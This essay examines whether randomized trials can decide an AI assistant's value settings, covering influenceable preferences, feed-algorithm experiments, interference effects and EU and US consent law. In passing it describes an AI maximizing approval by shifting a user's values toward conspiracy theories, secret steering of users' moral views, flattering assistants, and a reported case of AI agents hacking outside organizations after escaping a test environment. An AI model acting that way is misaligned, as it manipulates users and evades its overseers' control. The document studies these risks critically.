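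Alexandrova doesn't want to remove mixed claims from science, and an AI developer would need them too. She proposes that researchers make the hidden value judgments in these claims explicit, check whether the judgments hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. For an assistant that advises on quarrels, those parties would include people whose partners have complained about them to a chatbot.

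### When both groups approve

Advice from an AI may change the values people use to judge that advice. This is a problem for a developer who tries to avoid taking sides by letting users decide, for example by giving people one setting or the other and asking a year later whether they are glad of the advice they got.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called Bob. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He would now rate each exposure at −100, but the first one makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 points on the first exposure, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

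Something similar can happen in a randomized comparison even if nobody intends it. For example, Ruth and Tom might have started out with the same values, but Ruth's assistant stressed her promise to keep her mother out of a care home, while Tom's stressed his own health. A year later, Ruth still has her mother at home and has come to think that people who break such promises are selfish. Tom's mother is in a care home, and he has come to think that nobody should ruin their life over a promise. The table shows how good each result looks, out of 10, according to three sets of values.

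| Judged by | Mother at home | Mother in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| The values both started with | 5 | 6 |
| Ruth's values after a year | 9 | 2 |
| Tom's values after a year | 3 | 8 |

If everyone in the trial is like Ruth or Tom, the developer sees only two of these six numbers. Ruth's group reports a 9 and Tom's an 8, so the assistant that stresses the promise scores higher. Yet by the values everyone started with, the care home was slightly better, and by Tom's new values it was much better. Adding a million people to each arm would make the developer more certain that Ruth's group reports higher scores, but it wouldn't reveal the other four numbers.

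The developer could ask people at the start what they would count as a good result and judge by that. This protects them from an assistant that wins approval by changing their views, but it also holds them to views they may have good reason to give up. Judging by a conspiracy theorist's original values, for example, would mean the assistant should keep feeding him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose values count, including a person's first values, their last ones, and whatever they hold at each moment. Each either can reward influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing.

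We also can't tell good influence from bad by looking at the ratings. Suppose Bob grew up believing a conspiracy theory and an AI could talk him out of it. He might hate the first conversation and be grateful for all the later ones, which would produce the same numbers as before. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that institutions often shape what people want deliberately and with good reason, as when schools teach tolerance or health services try to stop people smoking. They think developers should govern how an AI changes its users' values, so that users still endorse the changes on reflection and aren't manipulated into them.

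Lawyers and economists face the same problem. A common test for a policy that steers people's choices is whether it makes them better off "as judged by themselves". *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that this test gives no single answer when an experience transforms the person who has it, because people might end up happy with either choice. Even a trivial choice can raise this problem. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Cass Sunstein's example of Mary, who prefers whichever health plan she was automatically enrolled in.

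Later approval still has some value. Most settings will probably change people's values much less than in the table, and someone who has cared for a parent for a year may have learned something about such promises. The developer needs to distinguish what Ruth has learned from what the assistant has talked her into. The developer could tell her about the other version and the arguments that version gave Tom, then see whether she still approves of her own. It could ask carers who used neither version to judge both results. It could also record how far each setting moves people's values and treat a large shift as a warning, however pleased they are. These checks would help, though they could not prove that Ruth is right.

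### A split that no data would end

Moral disagreement can look just like equipoise, which is real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better. If half of ethicists think an assistant should urge people to keep their promises and half think it shouldn't, a developer might take the split as a reason to run a trial.

The Riverside trial's three authors disagreed beforehand about a factual question, whether the class would change what students bought. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had found earlier that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat bad, but reported eating meat about as often. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer expected students to buy substantially less meat. The students' receipts gave Schwitzgebel a good reason to change his mind.

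Someone who thinks animals have no moral claim on us could have predicted the drop in meat purchases exactly and still think the class had misled its students. Singer would still think that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong if purchases hadn't dropped at all. A trial can't settle their dispute, because they don't disagree about anything it measures.

A trial of two moral positions usually fails Freedman's condition, however well the developer runs it, because nobody can expect its result to settle the dispute. Premise 4 of Meyer's argument then fails, because the comparison doesn't give the developer the knowledge it needs to choose. Premise 2 is also in doubt, because many people on each side think they know which arm is worse.

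The comparison may still be no worse than giving everyone an untested setting, but the developer shouldn't present the result as evidence for one side of the moral question.

### Disputes that turn on facts

A defender of trials can reasonably reply that many moral disputes are partly about facts. People who disagree about morality often agree about what is harmful. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on well-being, and a Kantian, who judges them by whether they respect people, both think it is wrong to beat or deceive one's partner, though for different reasons. If one setting leads to more violence in a trial, both have a reason to reject it.

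For example, someone who values freedom might argue that adults may choose a flattering assistant as long as a label warns them about it. This argument assumes that the label protects people, though the dispute looks like one about paternalism. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels change what people think of a flattering assistant without reducing its effect on them. A defender of free choice can accept this result without giving up any principle, but would need a better safeguard than a label.

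Alexandrova suggests one way to use such agreement, and Carroll and colleagues suggest another. Alexandrova's second rule is to check whether the value judgments behind a measure survive people's disagreements. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, one of which is *unambiguous desirability*. An AI's behavior meets this standard only if every version of the person who could result would rate the behavior at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. An assistant has to answer somehow, so its nearest equivalent to doing nothing is to keep the present setting. The developer could adopt a new setting when it does at least as well as the present one, both by the values people start with and by the values that either setting would give them. Neither result in the table about Ruth and Tom passes this test against the other. A setting that reduced violence and left people just as free to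 decide for themselves would probably pass.

This reply covers many of the decisions AI developers face, but people who agree on which outcomes matter can still weigh them differently. Suppose that, for every 10,000 users, one setting prevents 30 broken friendships but leaves 100 more people feeling unable to make a decision without the assistant. People might disagree about whether to accept that trade, but the trial would still have been useful because they would know what they were disagreeing about.

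Developers also can't learn some of the relevant facts from any trial of an assistant. For example, how much chickens suffer matters enormously to the ethics of meat, but developers can't find that out by tracking what users buy.

### Five value settings

The table sorts five settings by how far a trial could decide them, assuming that it is large and lasts long enough.

| Value setting | What a trial could show | What it would leave open | How far it could decide |
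|---|---|---|---|
| How the assistant words a suggestion to seek help when a user describes violence | Which wording gets more people to safety | Very little | Almost completely |
| How readily it questions a user's account of a quarrel | Effects on cruelty, dependence and both partners' lives | How to weigh one partner's interests against the other's | Mostly |
| How warm it is | Effects on loneliness, attachment and time with friends | Whether attachment to a machine is bad in itself | Partly |
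| Whether it tells users that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong | How far views and purchases change | Whether eating it is wrong | Hardly at all |
| Whether it secretly steers users' moral views | How well the steering works | Nothing that could justify using it | Not at all |

The first setting resembles a medical question because nearly everyone wants people in danger to reach safety, but nobody knows which wording works best.

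The second depends on whom the developer measures. If the developer asks only the users, it will learn whether they like having someone question their account. If it also asks their partners, and looks separately for people in danger, it can learn much of what people on different sides of the argument want to know.

Warmth is harder to judge because it can change what people approve of. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Someone who has come to want an AI companion will naturally think well of the setting that gave her one. A trial can still measure loneliness and time spent with friends, and large harms to either would be a strong reason against the setting. If the trial finds no harm, people will still disagree about whether such an attachment is sad or merely unusual.

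The question about meat is mostly a matter for argument. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though, 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to decide for themselves, and others worried about bias but disagreed about whether it was Western, left-wing or right-wing.

But an AI assistant that takes no position can still change what people do. In the follow-up study, teaching assistants presented both sides in discussion, and students bought less meat even when their teacher wasn't a vegetarian, although the assigned reading argued for one side. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, the industry would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. An AI assistant might have a noticeable effect if it brought up the ethics of meat whenever someone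 asked for a recipe, or if it never mentioned it. Whether that effect is a reason for or against raising the subject depends on the ethics of eating meat, which the trial can't settle.

Premise 2 does not hold for secret steering, because it would be wrong to release this setting to anyone as a product. Researchers can still study it with volunteers, as Teng and colleagues did, to learn how to detect and prevent it.

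Where a trial can't decide, the developer needs another way to choose. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of well-being research depends on making value judgments openly, involving the people concerned and paying attention to conflicts between values, rather than on getting well-being right. A developer deciding how its assistant should discuss eating meat could likewise publish its rule and its reasons, hear from both farmers and animal advocates, and have the assistant set out the main arguments when a user asks. A trial could then answer the more modest question of whether people on each side think the assistant has described their view fairly.

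## Social-media feed experiments: effects on a whole society

The trials described so far compared users with different settings, mostly as if each user's outcome depended only on her own setting. That assumption is reasonable for the wording of a suggestion to seek help, but less so for a setting that changes how people treat one another. If an assistant makes its users more aggressive in arguments, the people they argue with suffer too, including those who use a gentler assistant. A trial could then lead to the wrong choice of setting for everyone, even if it included millions of users and measured each user's outcome accurately.

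Social media researchers have faced this problem for years. Critics say the algorithms that choose which posts people see make Americans hate their political opponents. Researchers can change the algorithm for one volunteer, but her friends, relatives and the politicians she follows will still be using the old one.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run several trials around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best known. The researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds and randomly assigned those who consented to keep the normal algorithmic feed or get a chronological one, with the newest posts first. The trial ran from late September to late December.

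People given the new feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). But the trial found no significant effect on affective polarization (hostility toward supporters of the other party), how far apart people were on political issues, what they knew about politics, or whether they said they had voted.

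In two related trials, researchers also detected no effect on polarization. In one, which had about 23,000 Facebook users according to Princeton SPIA (2023), they removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. In the other, they cut what people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third.

### What the null results mean

Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quotes Guess and colleagues as writing that their findings "rule out even modest effects" of feed algorithms on polarization in individuals. Meta went further, saying in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization.

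AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* challenges these conclusions, arguing that people were unlikely to report big changes in their politics after only three months. Guess and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a longer trial might be necessary.

Another objection is that the comparison group, the people who kept the algorithmic feed, did not have the usual version for part of the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other Facebook data, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when these changes could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than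 in the chronological one, and some of that difference may have come from the temporary measures. Meta says it was open about them, but the project's independent observer said the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

This objection weakens the finding on misinformation more than the one on polarization. For polarization, the more important limitation is that people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had the algorithmic one. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues acknowledged this. If the algorithm makes a man angry and he posts something vicious, his sister may read it even if she has the chronological feed. The trial therefore measured the effect of changing one person's feed while nearly everyone else's stayed the same.

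In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate how much this and other limitations matter. He says the 2020 trials show an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. But the trials changed only part of what a person saw, for a short time, and didn't change what their friends and family saw. He thinks the effect on the whole country is probably 10 or 20 times what such trials would measure. That would turn an effect just under 0.03 into 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and about half of the rise. The multiplier is a rough guess, and Cunningham doubts for other reasons that social media caused most of the rise. Still, his estimate shows that a tiny effect on individuals is compatible with a large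 effect on a society.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Later researchers found ways to change feeds without a platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

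The trial lasted ten days, and Piccardi and colleagues left feeds unchanged for the first three. They then moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others', with a separate control group for each change. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each difference to about three years of the rise in American polarization. They surveyed people only a day after the trial, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

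In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 9,386 volunteers to keep their usual feeds or use one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. One ranking favored posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and pushed down insults, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between participants' feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. This was partly because participants felt less warmly toward their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

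Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because less polarized users would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. That is plausible, but politicians might also learn to write divisive posts that the ranking wrongly scored as compassionate. The trial can't show which would happen, since a few thousand volunteers are too few to change what politicians write, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate the effects of changing every user's feed.

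### Does switching an algorithm off undo its effects?

The 2020 trial took the algorithm away from people who had been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing and adding an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so some people switched in each direction while others kept the feed they had.

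Switching the algorithm on shifted people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views, and the estimate was close to zero and precise enough to make a full reversal unlikely. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarization or which party people supported.

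Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow them as a result. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, so these people would still see the activists' posts after switching the algorithm off.

The algorithm's effects probably outlast its use, but the trial doesn't show this directly, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. Some people switched it on and others switched it off, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been unusual. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

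If the explanation is right, it also helps make sense of the 2020 result, because removing an algorithm after years of use may change little even if introducing it changed a lot. The same could be true of an AI assistant. If a developer made a warm assistant colder and its long-standing users stayed just as attached to it, the warmth could still have caused their attachment.

### An advocate and a mediator

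When one user's feed affects her friends, her experimental assignment affects their outcomes, which is called interference. Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion had this problem because moods that spread between friends could also have spread into its control groups.

A randomized comparison of individuals shows how people with setting A fare compared with people with setting B *in a population that contains both*. A developer choosing one setting for everyone needs to know how a population with only A would fare compared with a population with only B. The two answers are the same if people don't affect one another, but if they do, the randomized comparison can favor the wrong setting.

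As an invented example, suppose everyone takes their quarrels with neighbors to an AI assistant from the same company. The company could provide an advocate, which fights for its user, or a mediator, which looks for a settlement fair to both sides. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a representative, such as a lawyer, and a go-between, such as a matchmaker. The table shows how many points a user gains or loses from a quarrel.

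| | Neighbor has an advocate | Neighbor has a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| User has an advocate | −1 | +2 |
| User has a mediator | −2 | 0 |

An advocate facing a mediator wins 2 points for its user, while the neighbor loses points. Two advocates prolong the dispute and each side loses 1 point, while two mediators settle it with no loss to either side.

The company randomly gives half its users an advocate and the other half a mediator, and quarrels also pair people at random. Users with an advocate score −1 against another advocate and +2 against a mediator, so they average (−1 + 2)/2 = +0.5. Users with a mediator score −2 against an advocate and 0 against another mediator, so they average (−2 + 0)/2 = −1. Because users with an advocate average 1.5 points more, the company gives everyone an advocate. Every quarrel then has two advocates, and everyone scores −1. If the company had given everyone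 a mediator, everyone would have scored 0.

Neither a larger test nor different proportions would help. If a share *p* of users have an advocate, those users average 2 − 3p, users with a mediator average −2p, and all users together average −p².

| Share with an advocate | Average with an advocate | Average with a mediator | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.97 | −0.02 | −0.0001 |
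| 10% | +1.7 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 90% | −0.7 | −1.8 | −0.81 |
| 100% | −1 | none left | −1 |

At every stage of a rollout, users with an advocate do better than users with a mediator, even though the population gets worse off overall. The decline is also hardest to see at the start, when it would be easiest to reverse.

Letting users choose would have the same result, because each user does better with an advocate whichever assistant her neighbor has. A company that offered only mediators might also lose customers to a rival that sold advocates.

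The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody knows how often AI assistants create conflicts like this. Interference can also have the opposite effect and cause a test of individuals to understate a good setting's usefulness, as Stray and colleagues expect for their feeds.

### Counting both sides and assigning pairs

In this example, the easiest remedy is to measure what happens to both neighbors. In the half-and-half test, the two neighbors together lose 1 point on average when the user has an advocate and nothing when she has a mediator, so the company would see that the mediator is better. It would need a fairly even split, though, because if only 1% of users had an advocate, very few quarrels would have an advocate on both sides and the difference would nearly vanish.

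The company could also randomize by pair, giving both neighbors in a quarrel the same kind of assistant. Pairs with advocates would average −1 per person and pairs with mediators 0, the same averages as if everyone had advocates or everyone had mediators.

Both remedies require the company to know who is quarreling with whom. A good start would be to ask a panel of volunteers to bring along their neighbors or partners. But the company shouldn't search private conversations to match people who never asked to be matched, and many opponents will use another company's assistant or none at all.

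Neither remedy works when the effects spread beyond two people. A man who learns from his advocate that compromise is for losers may bring that attitude to work, and his colleagues may copy it. The company would have to assign whole communities to a setting to measure such effects.

### Assigning whole communities

The company could randomly assign the advocate to some towns and the mediator to others. If people quarreled only with others in the same town, towns with the advocate would average −1 and towns with the mediator 0, so the comparison would give the right answer.

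But people also quarrel with people from other towns. Suppose a share *x* of quarrels involve someone from a town with the other kind of assistant. Towns with advocates then average −1 + 3x, because their users sometimes beat users of mediators, and towns with mediators average −2x. If x is 10%, the averages are −0.7 and −0.2, so the mediator still scores higher, but by half the true margin. If x is more than 20%, the advocate scores higher and the company makes the same mistake as before. Online, where a quarrel may well be with a stranger in another state, 20% is not high.

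If the company assigned assistants by country, fewer quarrels would cross the borders between groups, but there are not many countries. Adding users within a country doesn't help, because a recession or an election can change how everyone there gets along. Suppose such events give countries' average scores a standard deviation of 1 point, whichever assistant they have. With ten countries in each arm, the company would detect a true difference of 1 point only a little more than half the time, even if each country had 50 million users. To detect a difference of 0.1 points equally well, it would need about 1,000 countries in each arm.

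A company can learn more from a few countries by comparing each with its own past, or by having each use one assistant for some months and then the other. But the second method assumes that the first assistant's effects disappear when people stop using it, and the results from X suggest that they may not.

Moral change is also slow. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. A community's ideas about how to treat an opponent could take years to change, partly because children learn them from their parents, so the developer would have to keep the setting the same through many model changes.

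Consent is also harder to get in a trial of whole towns. A woman who refuses to join a trial of individuals can keep her old assistant and mostly avoid the experiment, but in a trial of towns she would still live among neighbors who use the new one. The company could ask a town council for permission, much as the Reddit researchers should have asked the forum's moderators, but a council's permission isn't the same as each resident's own consent.

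These drawbacks are worth accepting only for settings that are likely to change how people treat one another. Those probably include whose side an assistant takes in a quarrel, but not how it words a suggestion to call a helpline.

### Does universal deployment do better?

Comparing individuals can mislead a developer and comparing countries is very hard, so a developer might do better to pick one setting and give it to everyone. In the example, a company that tosses a coin between the advocate and the mediator leaves its users at −0.5 on average, while one that trusts the misleading half-and-half test leaves them at −1. Meyer's argument fails here at premise 4, because what the company learns from the comparison leads it to the worse choice.

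Premise 3 also fails for some users. The average user in the test's mixed population scores −0.25, which is better than under the coin toss. But a user with a mediator loses 2 points whenever she faces an advocate, which is worse than any outcome when everyone has the same assistant.

The advantage of universal deployment is that it creates the society the developer wants to know about. If everyone has an advocate, the developer can observe how advocates affect one another. But, as with the retirement letter sent to every employee, there is no comparison group, so the developer can't easily tell which changes the advocates caused.

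Meta's emergency measures in 2020 show how hard it is to measure the effect of feed changes on a whole society. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy news fell at about the time Meta introduced the measures, but a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of their effect. The public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. If Meta had introduced some of them in randomly chosen states first, it could have learned much more about which ones worked. But it had a good reason not to make any state wait during an emergency.

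The wider dispute over social media also arises because platforms gave their algorithms to almost everyone, so researchers who want to know how the algorithms affected American politics have to rely on indirect evidence. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization, because the rise began 20 years before social media existed and other countries haven't had a similar one. These arguments are sensible, but they can't show what the United States would be like today if the platforms had designed their feeds differently.

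A developer could try to keep a comparison group by leaving a few users on the old setting, as companies often do. This helps answer some questions but doesn't solve the problem of interference. If 95% of users had an advocate and 5% kept a mediator, the mediator group would average −1.9 and everyone else −0.85. The company would conclude that the advocate helped people, when it had made nearly everyone worse off.

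A developer that plans to release a setting everywhere and has no strong reason to hurry can release it country by country, in random order and with long gaps. The countries still waiting show roughly what would have happened without the change, and the developer can stop if the first countries do badly. This approach has most of the drawbacks of any trial with few countries, and it would probably miss small effects. But the developer would learn even less by releasing the setting everywhere on the same day, and there would be no country left where people had never used it.

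## European and American rules that ask consent for a test but not for a release

Meyer criticizes people for judging a comparison more harshly than an untested release, but lawmakers can write the same judgment into law. If a developer needs every user's consent to compare two settings but nobody's consent to give one of them to everyone, a cautious lawyer will recommend the untested release. Some European and American rules work this way, though they do not currently cover most tests of an AI assistant's manner.

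### Testing on the public in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of what it does, for example in policing or border control, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development until a system goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore doesn't apply when a developer tries a new high-risk system on simulated users, but it does when the developer tries it on the public. The exact boundary is in dispute. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations, in OpenAI's case after escaping a test environment. Lawyers argued that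 the office had no authority over such testing because of the exemption.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets the conditions for trying a high-risk system on the public before release. The main ones are:

- The developer submits a plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, unless national law says otherwise.
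- The test lasts no longer than six months, though the developer can extend it by another six.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and the developer protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- It is possible to reverse and disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- Participants give informed consent.

The developer must get this consent in advance, after explaining the test's aims, conditions, expected length and possible inconvenience, according to Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024). Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and can have their personal data deleted.

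The Act makes one exception: a law enforcement test can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then do the participants no harm, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. Meyer also accepts testing without consent only where asking would ruin the results, but the Act limits this exception to law enforcement.

### What changes on release

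Under the Act, a developer doesn't need anyone's consent to put the same system on the market. But once the high-risk rules apply, it must show that the system meets requirements for things such as risk management and human oversight, and keep monitoring it after release. It must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

This difference is easier to defend than it looks. A test under Article 60 takes place before the developer has shown that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The Act doesn't count such a test as putting the system on the market, provided the developer meets all the conditions, one of which is consent. Users of the released system aren't given a chance to refuse, but by then the system has met the requirements.

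In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. As the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out, the delay does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, which isn't named in the delay, so they appear to have applied since August 2026. Read literally, the Act now requires an approved plan and consent for a test, while a developer can release the same system without yet meeting the high-risk requirements.

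A developer could dispute this reading, because the delay also covers Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Until that article applies, there may be no legally high-risk systems for Article 60 to regulate. But the amended law gives developers another reason to release early, because a system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt from most of them until its developer significantly changes its design.

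The same amendments made more tests possible. Article 60 originally covered only sensitive uses but now also covers regulated products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets individual countries allow tests of AI in some other products, including machinery. Both articles require consent. The amendments present wider testing as a way to foster innovation, so EU lawmakers evidently see these articles as permission to test and not only as a burden.

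### Whether a general chatbot is high-risk

Advising people about their quarrels is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, but a general assistant can also be used for some that are. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify such an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise.

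The law firm DLA Piper (2026) instead assumes that the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose of a system like ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Article 60 might not apply even to a high-risk assistant, because it covers tests *before* a system goes on the market. ChatGPT is already on the market, and making it slightly more willing to challenge users probably doesn't turn it into a new system. An ordinary A/B test of a value setting therefore probably needs no consent under the Act. This could change if the developer sold the assistant as a treatment for depression, because it might then be a medical device.

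### What counts as research in the United States

The Common Rule, the main American rule on research with people, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2018). It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (quoted in UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*). Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* explains generalizable knowledge as information that should expand knowledge in a scientific or scholarly field.

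Most company tests fall outside the rule because no federal agency pays for them. Many would also not meet its definition of research, since a company that wants to know which setting works better in its own product isn't necessarily trying to contribute to a scholarly field.

The Common Rule's definition of research depends on what the investigator hopes to learn, not on what happens to the people involved. The rule doesn't apply when a company compares two styles for its assistant and keeps the results to itself. If a university team with federal funding runs the same comparison in order to publish it, the team will usually need a review board's approval and the participants' consent, although a board can waive consent for some low-risk studies. The risk to users is the same, but more rules apply to the comparison meant for publication. A company can avoid those rules by not working with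 the university.

The rules differ for medical products. Marshall University compares the Common Rule's definition with that of the Food and Drug Administration, which covers any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a drug or device, and at least one human subject. Under the FDA's definition, a company can't avoid the rules by keeping its results private. But that definition applies only if the assistant counts as a medical product, and most chatbots are not sold as one.

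### The DETOUR Act

Some American senators have tried to require consent for companies' own experiments. They proposed the DETOUR Act in 2019, and 9to5Mac (2019) linked its rules on psychological experiments to the anger at Facebook. Senators from both parties reintroduced it in 2023, but it never became law, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists that version as defunct.

The *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act*, a 2023 bill in the U.S. Congress, would have applied to online services with more than 100 million users a month. Before doing behavioral or psychological research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users", a company would have needed users' explicit consent, not just their acceptance of the terms of service. Nobody under 17 could have consented. The company would also have needed an independent board's approval and would have had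 to tell affected users about such research at least every 90 days.

The bill is the clearest example of the asymmetry Meyer criticizes, because it required consent only when a company would "subdivide or segment" users into groups for the research. Under the bill, Facebook would have needed users' consent to hide gloomy posts from half of them and compare the two halves, but not to hide gloomy posts from everyone to cheer them up. If it had studied the effects of that universal change, it might have had to inform its users and have a board review the study, but it still would not have needed their consent.

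The bill's focus on emotions also has the odd result that a company with a better motive would find it harder to argue that the bill didn't apply. A company that tests whether a new manner relieves distress is clearly trying to alter emotions. One that tests which manner sells more subscriptions could say that it is only trying to alter purchases, though a regulator might not believe this.

### A more challenging assistant for distressed users

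Suppose a company with a billion users suspects that its assistant is too soothing. When a user writes that all her friends secretly hate her, the assistant sympathizes. The company wonders whether she would be better off if the assistant also asked what makes her think so. Clinicians disagree about this, but they agree that they would not challenge anyone in immediate danger, so the company excludes those users. It can try the change on 1% of users, or ten million people, and compare them with the rest, or it can release the change to everyone.

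The table shows what each set of rules would require. Other laws, such as those on data protection, could apply to both courses.

| Rules | Compare on 1% of users | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the assistant isn't high-risk or the change isn't a new system | Tell users it is an AI | Tell users it is an AI |
| AI Act, if this is a new high-risk system | Approved plan, consent, right to leave, time limit | No consent; high-risk requirements from December 2027 or August 2028 |
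| Common Rule, company acting alone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Common Rule, with federally funded researchers | Board review and usually consent | Nothing, unless they study it |
| DETOUR Act, if it had passed | Consent, board review and disclosure | No consent |

For an ordinary assistant, these rules let the company run a randomized comparison or release the new manner untested without asking anyone. They don't encourage an untested release, but they don't require the company to find out whether the new manner helps, either.

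The company would have more trouble if this were a new high-risk system. It could ask for consent, but Article 60 also requires that the system's recommendations be reversible. A user can ignore advice, but if she follows it and confronts a friend, she can't easily undo that. An authority that read this condition strictly might refuse to allow the test.

Asking for consent probably wouldn't prevent the company from learning. Suppose it asked the ten million people for consent on an ordinary day, explaining that the assistant might respond differently if they were upset, and a fifth agreed. If one in a hundred of those two million then became distressed during the test, the company could randomly assign 10,000 people to each manner. In the worked example, groups of that size were enough to get 98% of the possible gain. But the people who agreed might not be typical, and the same may be true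 of the volunteers in the trials of warm and flattering AI.

### Past abuses, lawsuits and the reward for not knowing

Defenders of stricter rules for research can point to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study. A researcher may gain from a participant's suffering in a way that a seller usually doesn't gain from a customer's. That is a good reason to protect research participants, but it doesn't show that customers are safe. A company that makes its assistant more flattering to increase daily use also has a motive that conflicts with users' interests.

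People harmed by a release can sue the company, but that doesn't justify requiring consent only for tests, because Article 60 makes developers liable for damage during a test too. Liability may also work badly after a universal release. A transcript might show that an assistant encouraged one man to stop his medication, but if the assistant made a million users slightly more isolated, none of them could easily prove it without a comparison group. A randomized comparison could provide that proof, and a company worried about lawsuits may see this as a reason not to run one.

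Critics can fairly say that rules requiring consent for a test but not for a release discourage companies from testing what they release, though this effect is easy to exaggerate. Current law does not restrict most product tests, and companies run many of them because they are profitable. Extra paperwork is most likely to stop tests that companies have little commercial reason to run, such as one that measures whether distressed users are better off a month later.

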